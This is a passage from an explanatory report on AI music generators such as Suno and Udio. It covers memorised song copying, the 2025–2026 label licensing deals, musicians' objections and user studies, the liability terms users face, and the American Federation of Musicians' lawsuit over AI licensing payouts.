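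A service could still trace a sample of its outputs and divide a pool of money according to the scores. Tracing 1,000 tracks against a collection the size of Sony AI's would take about 40,000 processor-hours, which a large company could afford. The scores wouldn't have to be perfect if everyone accepted the rule for dividing the money. But the money would go to different people under CLEWS than under the unlearning method, so musicians would have good reason to argue over which to use. A small sample would also miss most of the songs that the service rarely draws on.

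The scores don't show who owns what, either, because the method scores recordings. A high score for Pickett's track doesn't show whether the model used her voice, the pedal steel part or Alder's melody. If the model learned the tune from ten covers, the credit could be split among ten performers, with none for the songwriter. Attribution scores are more useful for narrowing down which songs to investigate in a dispute than for calculating each person's share.

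### What the licensing deals change

In late 2025 two of the three major record companies began to replace lawsuits with licences. Universal settled with Udio in October and announced that a new Udio service would train on "authorized and licensed music" and launch in 2026 (Universal Music Group, 2025). Warner settled with Udio on 19 November in a deal that covers its recordings and music publishing (Bloomberg Government, *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio*, 2025). It settled with Suno six days later.

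| Service | Universal | Warner | Sony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Licensed since October 2025 | Licensed since November 2025 | Suing |
| Suno | Suing | Licensed since November 2025 | Suing |

The Suno deal is leading the company to replace its models. Warner Music Group (2025) said that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire the existing ones. Suno has since signed deals with the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. In September, Shulman (2026) confirmed in *Introducing v6* that Suno would move entirely to v6, although tracks already made with the older models remain in circulation.

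Suno has disclosed little about what it trained v6 on. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said it drew on licensed data, user data and lessons from earlier work (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, 2026). The licensed music at launch came from Warner, and Suno was only then adding music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Suno's announcement doesn't specify which catalogues or how much music it used (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026).

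Suno told Music Business Worldwide that by "user data" it means preference data, not audio that users uploaded. The service generates two versions of each song and learns from which one the user prefers. One common way to train on preferences is to show the model the preferred and rejected outputs, which could pass on melodies that earlier models had memorised, even though a record of preferences contains no melody. Suno did not explain in its statement whether v6 was trained on generated tracks. Suno's earlier *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, made under a California law on training data, lists users' content among the sources for its models. Universal and Sony allege that v6 still exploits their music, which Suno denies.

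If Suno's v6 was trained on no Universal or Sony recordings, it should reproduce those labels' songs less often than its predecessors did. It could still learn the songs from covers in the licensed catalogues, and it could memorise Warner's hits. Running GEMA's prompts on v6 would be a useful test only if Suno turned off its lyric filter, which might otherwise hide copying by blocking the lyrics.

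The deals also limit what users can do with finished tracks. Warner Music Group announced that users would no longer be able to download songs made with free Suno accounts, and that paying users would have a monthly download limit, with the option to buy more. Suno has since introduced the limit. Shulman presents it as a way to stop people from flooding streaming services, and says it won't affect the vast majority of users.

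Udio has gone further by keeping users' tracks inside a "walled garden" under its agreement with Universal, where people can play and share them on Udio's platform. In July 2026 it adopted technology that protects its streams against unauthorised use, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). The Universal agreement also calls for fingerprinting and filtering, but the announcement doesn't explain whether the fingerprinting is meant to detect copies of existing songs.

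These limits reduce the harm from a copy but don't make copying less likely. A stranger who gets Alder's chorus from Udio can't easily put it on Spotify. But a musician on a paid Suno plan can still download one track and release it without knowing it contains someone else's tune.

Artists' consent is more limited than the announcements may suggest. Warner Music Group promises artists and songwriters a choice over whether new AI songs use their names, images, voices and compositions, but doesn't mention a choice over whether AI is trained on their recordings. Suno's opt-in products built around individual artists were still in development when v6 launched.

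Letting songwriters refuse the use of their compositions in new songs also poses a technical problem. If Suno has already trained on recordings of a song, the model might reproduce its melody even if the songwriter refused. To honour the refusal, Suno would have to leave the song out of training or reliably block its melody in the output, and no published test shows that any service can reliably block a melody.

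Universal's deal with ElevenLabs, signed the day after the v6 launch, puts more emphasis on participation. ElevenLabs (2026) describes a planned platform where fans can remix and reinterpret music by artists who have agreed to take part. Such a service is meant to copy songs, so the main task is to identify and pay the right people. That is easier when a user openly chooses a song than when a model reproduces one by accident.

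Like Sony, several songwriters' organisations and publishers have no deal with Suno and remain in dispute with it. The Canadian collecting society SOCAN sued Suno on 2 September 2026, joining Koda in Denmark and GEMA in Germany. The publisher Round Hill says it doesn't intend to settle, according to Music Business Worldwide. Even where a label has signed a deal, an American musicians' union disputes whether performers have received their share.

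Independent musicians have the least influence over these deals. Believe's artists can choose to take part, but songwriters with no label, publisher or distributor in an agreement have no licence to accept or refuse. Their best protection would be for Suno and Udio to leave their songs out of training, but outsiders can't check whether the companies have done so without a full list of the recordings used.

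## What musicians say about the risk and their trust in the tools

Suno and Udio publish no full list of the recordings they trained on, so musicians have to decide whether to trust the services without seeing one. Many musicians have objected to AI music. Some object that a company trained on their songs without asking, some that AI tracks will take their work, and some that a generator imitates their voice. All three objections would still apply if the model never copied a song.

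### Consent, income, voices and copied songs

In February 2025, 1,000 musicians and ensembles, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Hans Zimmer, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of background noise from recording studios. Read in order, the titles of its 12 tracks make up a sentence urging the British government not to legalise "music theft" for the sake of AI companies. The government had proposed letting AI companies mine copyrighted works unless the owner had reserved the right. The musicians implied that such a rule would silence human music.

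This protest is about consent and doesn't depend on a model reproducing anyone's song. The protesters would have got what they asked for if the government had dropped its proposal, but a model trained only on licensed music could still have copied someone's chorus.

The composer Ed Newton-Rex organised the album. A year earlier he had published the tests in which Suno and Udio produced passages resembling famous hits. Those tests supported his case by suggesting what the companies had trained on, but his objection to unlicensed training does not depend on them.

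Jason Isbell has brought a class action against Suno over imitated voices, and Houghton reports that the judge has refused to dismiss it. An American musicians' union is suing record labels over its members' share of AI licensing money. The table compares these lawsuits with GEMA's case over copied songs.

| Complaint | Example | Would a licence resolve it? | Would preventing copies resolve it? |
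|---|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | The silent album | Yes, if the musician agreed to it | No |
| Lost income | The union's suit | Only if enough money reaches the musicians | No |
| Imitation of a voice | The Isbell class action | Only if it covers voices | No |
| Copied songs | GEMA's case against Suno | Not by itself | Yes |

Research on musicians' attitudes can blur these differences. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes an earlier case study of working musicians in several genres, who focused on the threat to jobs and "artistic integrity". Their reasons included the tools' lack of transparency and creative control. Concern about "artistic integrity" could mean either a fear of releasing a copied melody or a dislike of letting a program make creative decisions.

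### A riff that one user recognised

One user study, *PAGURI* (Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues, 2024), did record a worry about copied music. In it, 24 people each used a text-to-music model, AudioLDM2, for about an hour. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, and most were Italian master's students in music and acoustic engineering. Six played in a band or orchestra, and six were producers, mastering engineers or DJs. Only one of the 24 already used text-to-music tools, so the results mostly describe first impressions.

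Participants could also upload up to five recordings to personalise the model. The program trained the model further on these recordings for 3 to 15 minutes and linked them to an invented word, such as "sas", that the participant could use in later prompts. In total, participants wrote 304 prompts, generated 1,148 audio files and personalised a model 38 times.

One participant commented that a riff generated this way was "too similar to that of the input data, at risk of plagiarism". Models trained on few recordings tend to copy them, and this one was trained on at most five. The participant could recognise the riff because they had supplied the recordings, but a Suno user would not recognise a riff copied from a record they didn't know.

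After each round, the researchers asked about sound quality, the match with the prompt and the participant's expectations. The other 23 participants may also have worried about copying without mentioning it, so the comment doesn't show how common the worry is among musicians.

Another participant, a DJ or producer, thought the tool could give musicians realistic sounds with very little effort, but feared it would "allow anyone to copy any style in very little time" and undercut the original artist with cheaper copies. A copyright claim over a song would not address that worry, which is about imitation and income. Others liked personalisation because it could give them a signature sound, though Ronchini and colleagues point out that anyone could also use it to copy someone else's.

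AudioLDM2 was also too weak to raise some of the concerns that Suno does. A participant who asked for a "daft punk style song" got something closer to punk rock, and "linkin park" produced the sounds of a natural park. Those results give a musician little reason to suspect that the model has memorised either group's songs. But many prompts named famous people or groups, and one was for a flute playing "My Heart Will Go On", which suggests that ordinary users often ask for existing music.

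### What a musician can check before releasing a track

Nadia Holt, an invented singer, writes her own lyrics and asks Suno for a slow country waltz with pedal steel. She likes the chorus and releases the song. The chorus has the same tune as Alder's "Gravel Tuesday", which Holt has never heard.

None of the obvious checks would warn her. Her lyrics are original and the performance is new, so a lyrics search or an audio fingerprint would find nothing. A version-matching program might list "Gravel Tuesday", but probably among many false matches. She could play the track to friends, but they probably wouldn't know the song either.

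Some copies are easier to notice, such as the "chicago drill" track in which a voice named the rapper. A copied country chorus would not normally name the singer.

Holt's own experience can't reassure her much. Suppose she has released 50 generated tracks without a complaint. Even if every songwriter whose work was copied had noticed and complained, that record would be compatible with a copying rate of up to about 6%. In practice, a songwriter like Alder may never hear the track. A musician can therefore come to trust a generator after many tracks without trouble, even though this is weak evidence that it rarely copies.

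The risk also depends on how much someone releases. If one track in 10,000 contained a recognisable copy (an invented rate), a musician who released 20 tracks would have a 0.2% chance of releasing at least one copy. A producer who supplied 2,000 tracks to a background music library would have an 18% chance, so the same generator could be a reasonable risk for the musician but a poor one for the producer.

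### Who bears the loss

Suppose Alder hears Holt's track, has it removed from streaming services and demands payment. Holt didn't intend to copy him, but American copyright law doesn't require intent. She might argue that she had never heard his song. Alder could reply that the tune came from a model trained on Pickett's recording, so the model had access to the song.

Holt pays for Suno, so she may believe that she owns the song. On one help page, Suno tells users that they "are considered the owner" of songs they made on a paid plan. On another, *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?*, it says that users with commercial rights "generally are not considered the owner" because Suno generated the output. Suno keeps ownership of songs made on the free plan, and users can't use them commercially.

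The contract is more precise than either help page. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, an archive of the terms dated 10 August 2026, quotes a clause that assigns to paying users all of Suno's rights in "any Output owned by Suno". The clause gives users no rights in Alder's melody, because Suno has none to transfer.

*They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, a statement from the British composers' organisation PCAM, calls the assignment "legally meaningless in practice" because copyright law does not recognise AI-generated works. That is too sweeping for a song like Holt's, because she wrote the lyrics herself. But even a valid copyright in her track would not give her the right to use Alder's tune.

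Suno also declines to guarantee that using an output, such as this track, "will not infringe the rights of any third party", in a clause quoted by ConductAtlas' *No Warranty Output Will Not Infringe Third-Party Rights*. But Holt must guarantee that the material she submits infringes nobody's rights, according to ConductAtlas' *Submission Non-Infringement Warranty*. Her lyrics are original, so she has kept that promise.

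Suppose Holt spent $1,500 on mixing and promotion, pays a lawyer $2,500 and hands Alder the $600 the song earned. She has lost $4,600. Suno caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the last six months. If her subscription costs $10 a month, the cap is $100, or about 2% of her loss. Suno also excludes liability for lost profits, so she may recover nothing.

Holt could even owe Suno money. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Suno Parties* quotes a clause in which users agree to cover the losses and legal fees of Suno and its affiliates. According to Neon Music, an earlier version of the terms included claims from the "generation or use of any Output". If Alder also sued Suno over the chorus, Suno could try to pass the cost to Holt under such a clause.

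Alder hasn't signed this contract, so it doesn't limit whom he can sue. The Munich judges held Suno responsible for generating copied songs, regardless of its terms of use. The indemnity also applies only as far as the law permits, and Suno might not want the publicity of pursuing a subscriber. Still, as written, the terms leave Holt with nearly all the loss.

ConductAtlas counts similar disclaimers on 281 of the 343 online platforms it tracks and similar indemnities on 224. Suno's terms are therefore poor evidence that the company knows its models often copy songs. Still, the terms give no financial guarantee to users who trust Suno to avoid copying.

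Starstruck, Udio's planned service for reworking music by participating artists, may work differently. According to press reports cited in the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), users must choose an artist and a recording, and the participating rights holders own the resulting track. Users would therefore know whose song was in the track, but they would not own it to sell.

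### Why musicians use the tools anyway

Most participants in *PAGURI* said they would include the model in their creative process. When Ronchini and colleagues asked how, 37.5% said they would modify the generated audio, and about a third said they would use it only for inspiration. One participant would practise rhythm and improvisation with the model, and another would build tracks for choreography. One thought AI could give young artists more opportunities. Those who declined gave mainly practical reasons, such as the model's failure to follow instructions.

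Modifying a generated track makes it less likely to infringe only if the musician changes the copied part. If Holt replaced Suno's drums, hired a pedal steel player and sang the chorus herself, the tune would still be Alder's. If she rewrote the chorus melody, she might remove the copied tune without knowing it was copied. A musician who uses a track only for inspiration but keeps its tune runs the same risk.

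In *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), experienced producers made a track with a text-to-music model and a tool that separates recordings into parts. They found the model useful for ideas but hard to combine with human-made music, especially when they already knew what they wanted. They asked for more control and raised concerns about copyright and paying artists. A producer who keeps only a simple drum part probably takes less risk than one who keeps a generated chorus, because the drum part is less likely to contain much that anyone can own.

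A musician who is suspicious of a generator's training data may still use it. *I made this (sort of)* (2025) is a first-person account of experiments with commercial services that began in October 2023, partly to learn what their models had been trained on. The author typed in lyrics from existing songs to answer the question "is Suno trained on copyright protected work?" One early result set the line "Let the bodies hit the floor" in the style of closing-credits music for a made-for-television Christmas film.

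The experiments also made the author more interested in how Suno sets words to music. In later pieces, the author used the text of Ernst Toch's *Geographical Fugue* and material from a spam folder, and looked for ways to put a personal voice back into the polished results. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates why counting users is a poor measure of trust, since someone can test a service for copied music and still enjoy what it produces.

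Shulman also writes that Suno's team holds weekly writing camps with artists, producers and songwriters to learn how they use the service. This suggests that some professionals find it useful, but it doesn't show how common such use is or whether those musicians have considered the risk of copying.

### Whether licences and disclosure earn trust

Licensing could make a generator more acceptable to the musicians whose recordings it uses. Universal lets its artists opt in or out of AI training, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). If an artist opts out and the company honours that choice, the artist has the control that the silent album's musicians were asking for. Licensing helps a user like Holt less, because a model can still copy a song that its developer has licensed.

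A licence can also make a service less attractive to its existing users. heise online's *AI Music* reports that users were frustrated when Udio ended downloads after its deal with Universal.

*PAGURI* does not report whether participants would have trusted the model more if its training data had been licensed. An experiment could test this by telling one group of musicians that a generator was trained on licensed music and another group that the same generator was trained on unlicensed music, then asking separately whether they consider it fair and whether they would release its music. Musicians who rated the generator as fairer would not necessarily feel safer from copying.

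"Disclosure" can also mean several things. A label can show that AI generated a song, which listeners may not notice otherwise. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* cites a 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, in which 97% of 9,000 participants found AI-generated music indistinguishable from human-made music. But an accurate "made with AI" label on Holt's song would not show that Alder wrote the chorus.

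A public list of training recordings would be more useful to Alder, who could check whether Pickett's recording was on it. He still would not know whether the model could reproduce the song. A list of tens of millions of recordings would be of little practical help to Holt, but outside researchers could compare it with Suno's outputs.

To address Holt's worry, a company would need to publish how often ordinary prompts produce copies, or promise to pay if a track turns out to be a copy. Such a promise would give the company a financial reason to prevent copying. Suno told the Munich court that infringing outputs were extremely rare. If that is true, covering them should cost relatively little. If a company fears that users would enter published lyrics and then demand protection, it could exclude those tracks and still cover people like Holt.

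### The session musicians' lawsuit

Licensing has also caused a dispute over who gets the money. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and two Warner labels in New York. The union has 70,000 members, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. It alleges that Warner licensed recordings to Suno and Udio, and Universal licensed recordings to Udio, without paying the union members who played on them or telling the union which recordings they were.

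The claim depends on a labour contract, not on copyright. Article 21(a) of the union's Sound Recording Labor Agreement applies when a label uses a recording made under such an agreement since January 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The label must then pay the musicians what they would have earned under the relevant union agreement if they had made the recording for the new purpose. For some uses, such as video games, the contract instead gives them a percentage of the licensing revenue. The union argues that AI training is a new use. It wants damages and a ruling that the labels broke the contract.

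Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* reports that Universal's main defence is that the contract sets no rate for AI training. The wording partly supports this argument, because Article 21(a) takes its price from another union agreement, and if none covers AI training, there may be no price. Warner accuses the union of using the court to "place a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*.

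The missing rate is a weaker answer to the union's complaint about secrecy, because a label can report how it licenses recordings without knowing what it owes. The contract requires labels to list the recordings they license for a new use, the artists on them, the intended use and the company receiving them. But if the judge decides that AI training isn't a new use under the contract, the labels may not have to pay or provide the list.

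The union filed its reply on 4 September, arguing that the deals let its members' recordings be "fed into AI systems for commercial exploitation", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy. When the labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, they warned that AI music would replace human artists and reduce their royalties, but the union says the labels have shared none of the settlement money with its members.

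The complaint mentions the "Johnny B. Goode" outputs from the labels' 2024 lawsuit, but the union's case doesn't depend on models reproducing songs. If the union is right about the contract, a guitarist would be owed money for a recording used in training even if no model ever reproduced any of it.

Houghton (2026) reports in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering the motions to dismiss in mid-September. If he lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose their AI licences and the recordings they handed over. Session musicians could then learn which of their performances the labels had licensed, but the disclosures would not cover a songwriter like Alder, whose music reached a model without a licence.
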